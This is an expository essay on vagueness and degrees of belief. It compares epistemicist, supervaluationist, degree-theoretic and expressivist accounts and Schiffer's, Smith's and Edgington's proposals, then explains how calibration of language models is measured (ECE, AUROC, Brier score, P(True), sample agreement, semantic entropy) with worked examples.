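When someone makes an assertion, they intend the listener to recognise what they are claiming. An unknown threshold need not prevent this. We can understand "the Willis Tower is taller than the Empire State Building" without knowing the height of either building. Similarly, an epistemicist can say that "George is tall" means that George's height passes the threshold for "tall", whatever that threshold is.

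Speakers can put the threshold for "large" in different places, even for a fixed comparison class. MacFarlane imagines eleven apples on a table, from 92 mm across down to 52 mm. Someone could reasonably ask for "the large one", and we would hand over the 92 mm apple, or for "the four large ones", and we would hand over every apple of 83 mm or more. To know exactly what a speaker means by "large", we would need to know which threshold they have in mind, and usually they have not chosen one. Calling it "the threshold in this context" does not help. Similarly, if someone says "that's a nice one" without indicating any object, we cannot understand them just by describing the object as "the one they mean".

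Degrees of truth make the problem worse, because there are only four ways to sort two objects into large and not large, but infinitely many ways to give each a degree of largeness between 0 and 1.

An epistemicist might reply that communication succeeds if the listener hands over roughly the right apples. MacFarlane (2020), in *Indeterminacy as Indecision*, distinguishes getting the desired result from being understood. If a chemist tells an assistant to clean "this test tube" without indicating which, the assistant may happen to clean the right one but has not understood the instruction. The strength of the argument depends on the comparison between "this" and "large". "This" plainly fails when the speaker has no object in mind, whereas "large" works well without an exact threshold. MacFarlane takes this difference to show that an exact threshold is not part of what we communicate.

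### Borderline cases as indecision

MacFarlane's alternative is a form of expressivism, the view that certain kinds of sentences express something other than beliefs about facts. He models it on the philosopher Allan Gibbard's theory that "I ought to pack" expresses a plan to pack.

Suppose a new worker at an apple-sorting plant can see from a grid on the conveyor belt exactly how wide each apple is. The supervisor points to an apple 84 mm across and says, "That's a large one." The worker learns nothing about the apple's size. According to MacFarlane, the supervisor is proposing a plan to count apples of 84 mm and above as large, and the worker agrees by adopting it. An apple of 78 mm is a borderline case if their plans so far leave open how to classify it.

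Most uses of vague words combine plans with information. MacFarlane represents the content of a sentence as a set of pairs (w, h). Here w is a complete way that the facts could be, and h is a complete plan that includes an exact threshold for every gradable word:

"Richard is tall" = {(w, h) : Richard's height in w ≥ the threshold for "tall" in h}

To accept the sentence is to rule out every other pair. What this achieves depends on what the speakers already accept:

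- If they know that Richard is 189 cm tall, they agree to set the threshold no higher than 189 cm.
- If they have already set the threshold at 189 cm, they learn that Richard is at least that tall.
- If they know neither, they rule out combinations, such as a height of 186 cm with a threshold of 190 cm, without ruling out that height or that threshold on its own.

Ordinary speech provides some evidence for this account. If we know Miguel's exact height and he is a borderline case, it is odd to say "Miguel might be tall" or "I can't tell whether Miguel is tall". It is more natural to say "We could count Miguel as tall". But if we are comparing Miguel with a pole whose height we can only estimate, it is natural to say "Miguel might be taller than that pole" and odd to say "We could count Miguel as taller than that pole".

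The theory also explains why speakers can accept "some man is the last tall one" when no particular man seems to be the last. Every complete plan draws the line somewhere, but speakers have not chosen between the plans. Similarly, a class can accept that somebody ate the cookies without accepting that any particular child did. The sorites premises are tempting because speakers rarely have a practical reason to draw the line at one millimetre rather than the next. If two people have agreed to buy at least 15 balloons for a party, it is hard to object to buying at least 16 instead, but they cannot keep raising the minimum forever.

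The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the contrary view that speakers have no such freedom. If a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", its owner is not free to believe that it is seaworthy. On this view, learning that something is a borderline case should lower our confidence that the word applies, as evidence does. In the entry's example, a professor who learns that Martha is a borderline case of "woman" retreats to saying that Martha "might be a woman", the kind of sentence that MacFarlane finds odd. Intuitions about these sentences evidently differ, so intuitions alone cannot settle the matter.

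An expressivist can explain the ferry differently, because plans can be bad, and it would be reckless to plan to count a doubtful ferry as seaworthy when lives depend on it. MacFarlane also rejects the idea that drawing a line always gives a word a new technical meaning. If the supervisor calls the 84 mm apple large and an 83 mm apple medium, it would be very odd to object that the smaller apple "isn't really medium".

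People also have vague thoughts when they are not talking to anyone. MacFarlane replies that private classification involves decisions too, for example when someone chooses a team of tall players. He accepts that, on this view, a frog's thoughts about food are neither vague nor precise, because frogs do not plan how to apply their concepts.

More seriously, the range of thresholds that speakers leave open may itself have a hidden boundary. At the start of a conversation, everyone presumably rules out 160 cm as the threshold for "tall", but it is unclear whether they also rule out 165 cm or 170 cm. MacFarlane accepts that the range has exact limits and that the speakers may not know them. He argues that this is true of everything people take for granted together. People clearly take for granted that there have been black dogs, but it is less clear whether they take for granted that Nixon resigned.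 On this view, the unknown boundary is a fact about the speakers, and listeners do not need to know it to work out what "Richard is tall" means. This answers the objection about communication, but he has to assume that people's shared plans have exact limits, which is hardly easier to believe than that their words do.

### What the number 0.4 could mean

The theories give different meanings to the 0.4 for the man known to be 180 cm tall:

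| Theory | Is he tall? | What 0.4 represents |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes or no, but nobody can know which | A credence that he reaches the hidden boundary |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | The share of sharpenings on which he is tall |
| Degree theory | True to some extent | The degree to which "he is tall" is true |
| Expressivism | Not yet decided | How far the speaker leans towards counting him as tall |

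Only epistemicists treat the number as a guess about a fact, and on their theory nobody could check the guess. Fine's theory does not supply a number. To get 0.4 from thresholds between 176 cm and 186 cm, we have to give every threshold in the range equal weight, and the way people use the word may not justify equal weights.

MacFarlane would resist giving an exact number. A speaker can be more committed to counting a man of 182 cm as tall than a man of 180 cm, because any plan that includes the shorter man also includes the taller one, but this only ranks the cases. The speaker may think there is a 40% chance that they will eventually decide to count the 180 cm man as tall. On MacFarlane's view, that is a prediction about the decision, not a 40% chance that the man is tall.

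The theories agree that the 0.4 for the unmeasured man is a credence about his height, because neither of his possible heights is a borderline case.

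## Whether belief about borderline cases follows the laws of probability

Credences should follow the laws of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow should have a credence of 0.3 that it won't, and should not be more confident that it will rain with thunder than that it will rain. If the 0.4 for the man known to be 180 cm tall is also a credence, the same laws should relate it to the speaker's other attitudes.

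The laws of probability require credences in a sentence and its denial to total 1, and even this rule is open to dispute for borderline cases. Commenting on MacFarlane, Williams notes that someone who takes borderline sentences to be neither true nor false should have a credence of 0 in both "he is tall" and "he is not tall". Most of the debate, though, is about sentences that join two borderline claims with "and".

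### Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief

Suppose somebody is about to flip two fair coins. We believe to degree 0.5 that the first will land heads, and to degree 0.5 that the second will. Neither result affects the other, so we should believe to degree 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both will land heads.

Now suppose that one coin is borderline shiny and another is borderline old. After a good look at both, we half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second is old. Multiplying would again give 0.25 for "the first is shiny and the second is old", but as MacFarlane points out, it does not seem irrational to half-believe the whole sentence.

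Schiffer concludes that there are two kinds of partial belief. Standard partial belief is ordinary credence, which obeys the laws of probability. Vagueness-related partial belief is our attitude to borderline cases. It obeys the rules that many degree theorists use for truth, including the minimum rule, under which the degree of "A and B" is the lower of the degrees of A and B.

One of Schiffer's examples involves both uncertainty about facts and partial belief about borderline cases. Tom Cruise loses his hairs one at a time and gains a little fat with each, until he is borderline bald and borderline fat. In *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, Wright (2006) supposes that an onlooker who cannot weigh Tom or count his hairs has a credence of 0.6 that he weighs more than 220 pounds and 0.6 that he has fewer than 7,000 hairs. If the two claims are independent,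 the onlooker's credence that both are true should be 0.36, so the onlooker should lean towards each claim and against the conjunction. But an onlooker who hesitantly accepts "Tom is fat" and "Tom is bald" can accept "Tom is fat and bald" just as hesitantly.

This is a problem for epistemicists. If "fat" and "bald" have hidden boundaries, the onlooker is ignorant of a fact in all four cases and should multiply degrees of belief for both pairs. An onlooker who believes each of ten independent borderline claims to degree 0.5 should then believe all ten together to degree 0.001, approximately.

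An epistemicist can reply that people who do not multiply are making a mistake. Wright imagines a competent speaker who believes in hidden boundaries and does multiply. Wright thinks this speaker is wrong about philosophy but fully understands "bald", so a person can understand a vague word without having Schiffer's special attitude.

The coins are also a weaker counterexample than they look, because the laws of probability require multiplication only when two claims are independent. If we believe each of two claims to degree 0.5, our degree of belief in both together can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Suppose we hesitate over "shiny" and "old" for the same reason, such as doubt about how generously to apply words to old coins in general. Both claims are then true on a generous standard and false on a strict one, so believing the pair to degree 0.5 is consistent with the laws. Schiffer's argument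 works only if the two hesitations are independent, and it is hard to tell whether they are.

"This coin is shiny and not shiny" would be a cleaner test, since the laws of probability assign a contradiction probability 0 whatever the source of the hesitation. Schiffer's rules assign it 0.5 if the coin is halfway between shiny and not shiny, and he accepts that result.

Whether people do multiply is partly a question for experiments. Wright describes a metal cube on the border between red and orange and between warm and hot, and predicts that people would be no more reluctant to call it "orange and warm" than to call it "orange" or to call it "warm". *The Experimental Approach to Vagueness* (Matthews 2018) defends the use of such evidence because philosophers of vagueness are trying to describe something. *Typicality, Graded Membership and Vagueness* (Hampton 2007) traces intuitions about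 degrees of membership to prototypes, the typical examples with which people compare new cases. That suggests asking how closely the cube resembles a typical orange and warm thing. This degree of resemblance need not be the product of its resemblance to a typical orange thing and its resemblance to a typical warm thing.

An experiment would have to use both of the Tom Cruise pairs. People often misjudge how likely two ordinary events are to occur together, so a failure to multiply their degrees of belief for "fat and bald" would support Schiffer only if the same people did multiply them for the weight and the number of hairs.

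Schiffer also tries to explain vagueness in terms of vagueness-related partial belief. Very roughly, a claim is indeterminate if someone in an ideal position to judge it could have this attitude to it. Wright objects that a neurological disorder might give someone the same attitude to "it will snow tomorrow", which is not borderline. Schiffer therefore adds that the person's concept, such as baldness, must produce the attitude. Wright replies that the attitude is then an effect of the concept's vagueness and cannot be what the vagueness consists in.

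### Two problems with Schiffer's rules

Suppose that Tim is 180 cm tall and Tek is 181 cm, and that we believe "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4 and "Tek is tall" to degree 0.5. Under Schiffer's rules, "Tek is not tall" also gets 0.5. This gives:

- "Tim is tall and Tek is tall": the lower of 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.4
- "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall": the lower of 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.4

The second sentence calls the shorter man tall and the taller man not tall, so nobody should find it as believable as the first. MacFarlane, who adapts the example from the philosopher Rosanna Keefe, thinks it shows that Schiffer's theory has the same problems as degree theories. As with Fine's pink and red blob, the minimum rule ignores how the two parts of the sentence are related.

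The other problem arises when a speaker does not know the facts. For this case, Schiffer divides the speaker's belief into four parts: standard belief that a claim is true, standard belief that it is false, and vagueness-related belief for and against it. His basic law requires the four to add up to 1.

John does not know Mary's height. He has a standard belief of 0.3 that she is tall and 0.3 that she is not, and he thinks there is a 0.2 chance that she is each of two borderline heights. If he knew she was the first height, he would believe "Mary is tall" to degree 0.5, and if he knew she was the second, to degree 0.8. His vagueness-related belief that she is tall is therefore 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.26. The other 0.14 of the 0.4 chance that she is borderline is his vagueness-related belief that she is not tall.

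John is also unsure how much hair Frank has. He gives a 0.3 chance that Frank has 37 hairs, in which case he would believe "Frank is bald" to degree 0.5, and a 0.3 chance that Frank has 18 hairs, in which case he would believe it to degree 0.8. He gives a 0.2 chance to no hair and a 0.2 chance to 5,000 hairs, and he treats both as clear cases. By the same calculation, his standard beliefs are 0.2 for and 0.2 against, and his vagueness-related beliefs are 0.39 for and 0.21 against.

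MacFarlane then applies the principles that Schiffer uses in his own worked examples to "Frank is bald and Mary is tall":

| Part of John's belief | Calculation | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, for | 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Standard, against | 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 | 0.44 |
| Vagueness-related, for | lower of 0.39 and 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Vagueness-related, against | higher of 0.21 and 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Total | | 0.97 |

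The missing 0.03 comes from applying the minimum and maximum rules to averages. John thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the combined claim is borderline, so his two vagueness-related beliefs should total 0.5, but they total only 0.47. If he instead applied the minimum rule to each combination of height and number of hairs and then averaged the results, his vagueness-related beliefs would be 0.307 for and 0.193 against, and the four parts would total exactly 1.

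This corrects the total but gives up the idea that John can work out his attitude to the combined claim from his overall attitudes to its parts. It also doesn't solve the case of Tim and Tek, whose heights are known. MacFarlane still finds the idea of two dimensions of belief compelling, but he objects that Schiffer has not said what rules govern them.

### Smith's single degree of belief

Nicholas Smith also averages over the possible cases, but he ends up with one number instead of four. Keefe (2016), in *Degrees of belief, expected and actual*, sets out his proposal that a person's degree of belief in a sentence is its expected degree of truth. "Expected" here has its statistical sense of an average weighted by probability:

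belief in S = P(w₁) × S(w₁) + P(w₂) × S(w₂) + … + P(wₙ) × S(wₙ)

Each w is a way the facts could be, P(w) is the probability the person gives to w, and S(w) is how true the sentence would be if w were the case.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that Don is 179 cm tall and a 20% chance that he is 184 cm. If "he is tall" is true to degree 0.3 at the first height and 0.8 at the second, our degree of belief that Don is tall should be 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.40.

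The formula gives ordinary probabilities when no possible case is borderline, because every S(w) is then 0 or 1. When the facts are known, only one term is left, and the degree of belief equals the degree of truth. Smith can therefore accept both answers about the coins, 0.25 for two heads and 0.5 for "shiny and old", without assuming two kinds of belief. His degrees of truth still follow the minimum rule, so the problem with Tim and Tek remains.

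Smith wants a single number because he thinks of a degree of belief as the strength of a tendency to act as if something were true. Our attitude to "Fido is dangerous" may reflect both vagueness and ignorance, but when Fido barks we cannot both back away slowly and run away screaming. Keefe replies that a single action need not come from a tendency with a single strength, because its causes may be too mixed for one number to describe.

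The degree of belief also doesn't settle whether we should bet. By Smith's formula, our degree of belief in "he is tall" is 0.4 for the unmeasured man, for the man known to be 180 cm, and for Don. We can use that number to set the odds we would accept on the unmeasured man, but Smith holds that we should not bet at all on the man of 180 cm, because nothing would decide the bet. Smith also describes a bet that pays out in proportion to how true the sentence is, but Keefe objects that nobody could settle how much to pay.

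Keefe adapts another case from the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. Someone who wants coffee may not want to drink a liquid half-way between coffee and tea, but might happily take a closed cup with an even chance of containing coffee. A degree of belief of 0.5 that the drink is coffee would therefore be a poor guide to what they will do. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision* argues more generally, against Smith, that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can make different decisions.

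Keefe's main objection is about people who know the same facts but differ in how readily they apply a word. Bob and Cam can both see Tek and know exactly how tall he is, but Bob is a little more inclined to call him "tall". It would be natural to say that Bob believes "Tek is tall" to a higher degree than Cam does. But Smith's formula gives them both the same degree of belief, equal to the sentence's actual degree of truth.

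One might answer that ordinary credences also depend on whether a sentence is true or false in each possible case, which is not up to the believer. Keefe replies that the probabilities are still the believer's own, so two people can differ as long as some fact is unknown. Once they both know how many siblings Mary has, they should agree on whether she has 11, but Bob and Cam can still differ after they know everything about Tek's height.

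The obvious fix is to replace the actual degree of truth in each case with the degree the believer judges it to have. Bob's degree of belief might then be 0.55 and Cam's 0.45. This fits how people differ, but their degrees of belief are no longer expected degrees of truth, and Smith's theory of truth no longer explains what people believe. Smith's fuzzy plurivaluationism might help a little, since it allows more than one acceptable assignment of degrees, but it does not determine which assignment is Bob's.

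Smith could also say that he is describing an ideal rather than real people. Keefe doubts that the ideal would be useful, since it would not predict what anyone does, and it could not guide action without a further account of where the degrees of belief came from. She concludes that we should not expect a theory of vagueness to supply degrees of belief at all. People faced with a borderline case say that they don't know, that a man is "tallish", or that he neither is nor isn't tall. They only sometimes have anything like a belief of a definite strength.

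### Edgington's degrees, which obey the laws of probability

Edgington keeps degrees for borderline cases but rejects the minimum rule. As Keefe (2021) explains in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, Edgington's theory gives each sentence a "verity", or degree of closeness to clear truth, and verities follow the laws of probability. If our beliefs about borderline cases should match the verities, those beliefs should follow the same laws.

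The difference lies in the rule for "and":

verity of "A and B" = verity of A × verity of B given A

The verity of B given A is the value B would have if we decided to count A as definitely true. If we decide to count Tim as tall, we have to count Tek as tall, because Tek is taller. So "Tek is tall" has a verity of 1 given that Tim is tall, and "Tek is not tall" has a verity of 0. "Tim is tall and Tek is tall" then has a verity of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall" has a verity of 0.4 × 0 = 0, as it should.

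We can picture these numbers using sharpenings. Suppose again that the admissible thresholds for "tall" are spread evenly from 176 cm to 186 cm. Tim reaches 40% of them and Tek reaches 50%. Tek is tall and Tim is not on 10% of them, and there are none on which Tim is tall and Tek is not. Keefe notes that supervaluationists can measure the share of sharpenings on which a sentence is true without treating that share as a degree of truth.

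For the two coins, Edgington's rule gives 0.25, at least if deciding to count the first as shiny does not affect whether the second is old. This conflicts with the intuition Schiffer started from, but the lower figure has some support. A coin that is clearly shiny and borderline old seems a better example of a shiny, old coin than one that is borderline on both counts. The minimum rule gives 0.5 to both, while Edgington's gives 0.5 to the first and 0.25 to the second.

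The sorites argument is harder for Edgington. On her theory, as on other degree theories, most of the argument's premises have values only slightly below 1, and the shortfalls add up. She compares this with the preface paradox, in which a careful author believes each statement in a book but writes in the preface that at least one must be wrong. If each statement has a small chance of being false, the author can reasonably believe each one and doubt that they are all true.

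Keefe points out that people believe each sorites premise and also believe the general claim that a man a millimetre shorter than a tall man is always tall, so they do not treat the premises like the statements in the book. On Edgington's theory, the general claim has a verity of 0, because every sharpening sets a cutoff somewhere. Edgington regards the individual premises as more basic, but few people have ever considered the premise about 180 cm and 179.9 cm. They accept it because a millimetre seems too little to matter, which is a reason to believe the general claim.

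The minimum rule does better with the general premise. On the degree theory described earlier, each individual premise is true to at least degree 0.99. The rule makes a general claim as true as its least true instance, so the general premise is also true to at least degree 0.99, which would explain why people find it convincing. The minimum rule goes wrong about Tim and Tek, and the laws of probability go wrong about the general premise, so neither set of rules fits all our judgements. The case of Tim and Tek seems to me the stronger evidence, because even after thinking about it people reject the claim that only the shorter man is tall, whereas they learn from the sorites argument that the general premise leads to a falsehood.

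Edgington also needs to explain why verities should behave like probabilities. Decock and Douven (2017) try to do this by representing concepts as regions of a space and arguing that verities come from how the concepts relate to one another there. Edgington suggests that verities do not conflict with ordinary truth and falsity, but *Verities and truth-values* argues that the two frameworks do conflict once we accept plausible principles connecting them.

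If we replace the degrees of truth in Smith's formula with verities, the resulting degrees of belief obey the laws of probability even when a speaker is unsure of the facts, because a weighted average of probabilities is itself a probability. So both kinds of hesitation could follow these laws, even though only one comes from ignorance of the facts.

### Ngo and Wentworth on vagueness as uncertainty about meaning

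The AI researchers Richard Ngo and John Wentworth had a similar argument on the discussion site LessWrong. In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, Ngo (2024) criticises the view that we should reason by giving credences to statements that are each either true or false. He thinks many statements are only partly true, and that we should judge whole models of the world instead of single statements.

In the discussion below the post, Ngo imagines a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. The friend has never thought about futures in which people have engineered themselves into a different species, uploaded their minds to computers, or had themselves frozen for later revival, so Ngo thinks there is no fact about whether the statement covers those futures.

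Wentworth replies that someone who reasons with probabilities can handle this by adding a latent variable, a quantity in a model that nobody observes directly. Here the variable is the meaning of the friend's sentence, and the words, the rest of the conversation and the friend's later explanations are all evidence about it. Some uncertainty about it may remain even for someone who knows every physical fact about the world. When Ngo asks what would resolve that uncertainty, Wentworth answers that nothing would.

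In Wentworth's example of a simple gas model, temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary. Someone who knows every particle's velocity can estimate the temperature very closely, but a little uncertainty remains, and the model contains nothing else they could measure to remove it.

For "tall", the latent variable would be the threshold. If we spread our credence evenly over thresholds from 176 cm to 186 cm, we get 0.4 for "Tim is tall", 0.5 for "Tek is tall", and 0 for "Tim is tall and Tek is not tall". Edgington's rule gives the same numbers, so Wentworth is right that we can represent vagueness with ordinary probabilities.

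It is less clear that these numbers represent uncertainty about anything. In the gas model, there is one temperature, and it explains the velocities. Ngo denies that the friend had one exact meaning in mind that would explain what the friend said. Wentworth says that the variables in a model need not stand for anything in the world, so he is not committed to an exact meaning that nobody can discover, which would be a kind of epistemicism. On his view, the 0.4 for Tim is a useful number in a model of how people use "tall", and calling it uncertainty does not show that there is a fact we are uncertain about.

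In a later comment on his post, Ngo argues that the probabilities fail even as arithmetic. With a single figure of 0.85 in place of his range of 0.8 to 0.9, the argument is:

1. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, so Wentworth should give it a credence of 0.85.
2. "Every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre" is true by definition, so it has a credence of 1.
3. Wentworth should therefore give a credence of at least 0.85 to "every point on the Earth's surface is equally far from the Earth's centre", which is clearly false.

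The last step is correct under probability theory, so any mistake must be in the premises. If one statement is certain, and together with a second it implies a third, then the third must be at least as probable as the second.

The first premise is plausible only if "sphere" has a loose meaning. The Earth's radius is about 21 km greater at the equator than at the poles, so anyone who knows this should give no credence to the claim that the Earth is a perfect sphere. A credence of 0.85 has to mean that there is an 85% chance that the speaker uses "sphere" loosely enough to include the Earth.

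The second premise is true by definition only if "sphere" has its strict, geometrical meaning, or if "equally far" is loose as well. Suppose that "equally far" is exact. There is then an 85% chance that "sphere" is loose and only the first premise is true, and a 15% chance that it is strict and only the second is true. The premises have credences of 0.85 and 0.15 but are never true together, so the conclusion can have a credence of 0 without breaking the laws of probability.

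If "equally far" instead becomes looser along with "sphere", the second premise is certain, and the conclusion means only that all points on the Earth's surface are about the same distance from its centre. A credence of 0.85 in that is reasonable. It sounds absurd because, without the word "sphere", we take "equally far" literally and think of mountains.

So the argument works only if the standard changes between the premises and the conclusion. Ngo partly anticipates this, since the original post uses the same example to show that rewording a statement can change its implied context. He takes this as a reason to evaluate whole models. We would then say that all points are equally far from the centre in the spherical model, and ask separately how well the model fits the Earth. This is sensible, but a person who uses probabilities can do it too.

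The argument would also count against degrees of truth. If "the Earth is a sphere" is true to degree 0.85, and "if the Earth is a sphere, then all points on its surface are equally far from its centre" is true to degree 1, the usual rule for conditionals makes the conclusion true to at least degree 0.85. Ngo concedes that most formal accounts of partial truth seem useless, so he may accept this. But then the example gives no reason to think that vagueness in particular breaks the laws of probability.

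"Sphere" is not a good test of vagueness because, like "straight" and unlike "tall", it has an exact meaning that people often apply loosely. Wentworth made a related point about Ngo's example of a shop "500 metres away", which was that the error in such a statement is a distance, not a degree of truth. The problem disappears with "tall". If we believe "Tim is tall" to degree 0.4, and are certain that Tek is taller and that anyone taller than a tall man is tall, we should believe "Tek is tall" to at least degree 0.4. We do, since we believe it to degree 0.5.

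Ngo's earlier question about what would resolve the uncertainty is therefore a better objection than the one about the Earth. Wentworth's credences can obey every law of probability, but if nothing could settle whether Tim is tall, nobody can check whether 40% of the claims Wentworth believes to degree 0.4 are true.

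## What calibration measures in a language model

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the answers are right. If a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on each of 100 days, we can count the wet days and see whether there were about 40. We can check other ordinary factual claims in the same way, but nobody can check whether 40% of the borderline claims that Wentworth believes to degree 0.4 are true.

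### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration for a system that gives a confidence with each answer:

P(the answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

The vertical bar means "given that".

Few answers in a real test share exactly the same confidence, so researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence. They then compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, which is the share of its answers that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, with larger bins counting for more:

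ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, and Σ sums over all the bins. The vertical bars mean that we ignore the sign of the gap.

Suppose a model answers ten factual questions:

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra | 0.9 | Yes |
| Chemical symbol for gold | Au | 0.9 | Yes |
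| Year the Berlin Wall fell | 1989 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Author of *Middlemarch* | George Eliot | 0.9 | Yes |
| Largest planet in the solar system | Jupiter | 0.9 | Yes |
| Atomic number of tin | 50 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Number of moons of Mars | 2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Capital of Kazakhstan | Almaty | 0.5 | No (Astana) |
| Year the Suez Canal opened | 1859 | 0.5 | No (1869) |
| Longest river in Asia | Mekong | 0.5 | No (Yangtze) |

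All five answers at 0.9 are correct, and two of the five at 0.5 are correct, so:

ECE = 5/10 × |1.0 − 0.9| + 5/10 × |0.4 − 0.5| = 0.1

The model is underconfident about the first five questions and overconfident about the rest. Its average confidence over all ten is 0.7, and so is its accuracy. If we had put all ten answers in one bin, the two errors would have cancelled out and the ECE would have been 0. The score therefore depends partly on how researchers choose the bins.

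### Why a calibrated model can be uninformative

Suppose a second model gives the same ten answers but states a confidence of 0.7 every time. Seven answers are correct, so its ECE is 0, which is better than the first model's. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) uses the same kind of example to show that calibration describes a whole set of answers and does not identify which ones are right. The second model's confidence does not help a user decide which answers to look up, while the first model's narrows the search to five.

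Calibration also differs from accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is right 99% of the time and always states 80% confidence is not.

The first model does better on two other common scores. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Seven correct answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 15 of the first model's pairs and ties in the other 6, so its AUROC is (15 + 3) / 21 = 0.86. The second model's is 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank the answers, so halving all of the first model's confidences would make it badly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

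The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and the first model scores 0.13 and the second 0.21. A forecaster gets the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability it actually assigns, but the score does not measure calibration alone. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. No perfectly calibrated model can score worse than that, so any model that scores above 0.25 is miscalibrated.

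### Where the confidence comes from

Each of these scores requires a confidence for every answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. Researchers can get the confidence in several ways, and what counts as correct depends on the method.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave Anthropic's models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and used the probability of each letter as the confidence. An answer counted as correct if it matched the answer key. The largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, but only in a suitable format. If a model has to write out its answer, it divides the probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington"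 and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" also made calibration much worse.

The idea that language models "know what they know" comes from the same paper, whose main method measures a model's estimate that its own answer is true. The model first answers a question. A second prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the option "True", called P(True). The answer is correct if it agrees with what Kadavath and colleagues call "accepted truth in the wider world". P(True) was poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples and reasonably well calibrated when it contained several.

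Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before proposing an answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the fraction that were correct as the right value for P(IK). This measured calibration against a success rate rather than the correctness of one answer. The largest models were very well calibrated on trivia questions like those in their training, but often poorly calibrated on other tasks.

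In this work, "knowing" an answer means only being likely to answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". About three-quarters of those numbers are composite, meaning divisible by some smaller number other than 1. A model that picked numbers at random would therefore have a P(IK) of about 0.75 without knowing what "composite" means.

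In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) also measure confidence before the model answers. They ask the model whether it can answer the question accurately, and use the probability of "Yes" as its confidence. The model counts as knowing the answer if it answers correctly when it always chooses the most probable next token. They include only questions with "definite and clear-cut answers" and leave out contentious ones.

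Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage, even when the company does not release token probabilities. They then judge whether the answer is correct using whatever the test provides, such as an answer key or a checked proof. But the model generates the percentage as text, and Dixon (2026) warns in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that it may reflect rounding or the model's habits in following instructions.

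**Agreement among repeated samples.** If we ask a model the same question 50 times and 35 of the answers are "Paris", we can take 35/50 = 0.7 as its confidence in "Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use this method in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They grade only the most common answer, which is correct if it matches the reference answer. The other 15 samples lower the confidence but do not count as errors.

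Agreement seems to be among the better signals. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia, school mathematics and programming problems. Two methods based on agreement did best overall, but the results varied with the task and with whether the models reasoned before answering.

These methods can give different results for the same model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. Anyone who calls a model calibrated therefore has to specify which kind of confidence and which questions they mean.

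### Semantic entropy

Measuring agreement is harder when a model answers in full sentences, because it can word the same answer in many ways. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) therefore group answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in one group and "Lyon" goes in another.

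They then calculate the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

Here c is a group of answers with the same meaning, P(c) is the probability that the model gives an answer from that group, and ln is the natural logarithm. If every answer means the same thing, the entropy is 0.

Suppose ten samples consist of "Paris" five times, "It's Paris" four times and "Lyon" once. By meaning, there are two groups, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1:

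−(0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.33

If we treated the three wordings as different answers, the entropy would be 0.94, and the model would seem far less certain than it is.

Semantic entropy distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on the exact wording. The method detects answers that vary between samples, so it cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. It also depends on how finely we group the answers. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began, so the entropy was high even though the answers did not conflict.

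"Semantic" here means only that the method groups answers by meaning, and has nothing to do with vague words. If a model answers in ten different ways that the 180 cm man is tall, its semantic entropy is 0, even though he is a borderline case. The "semantic calibration" that Nakkiran and colleagues study is likewise calibration after grouping answers by meaning.

### What a token probability is a probability of

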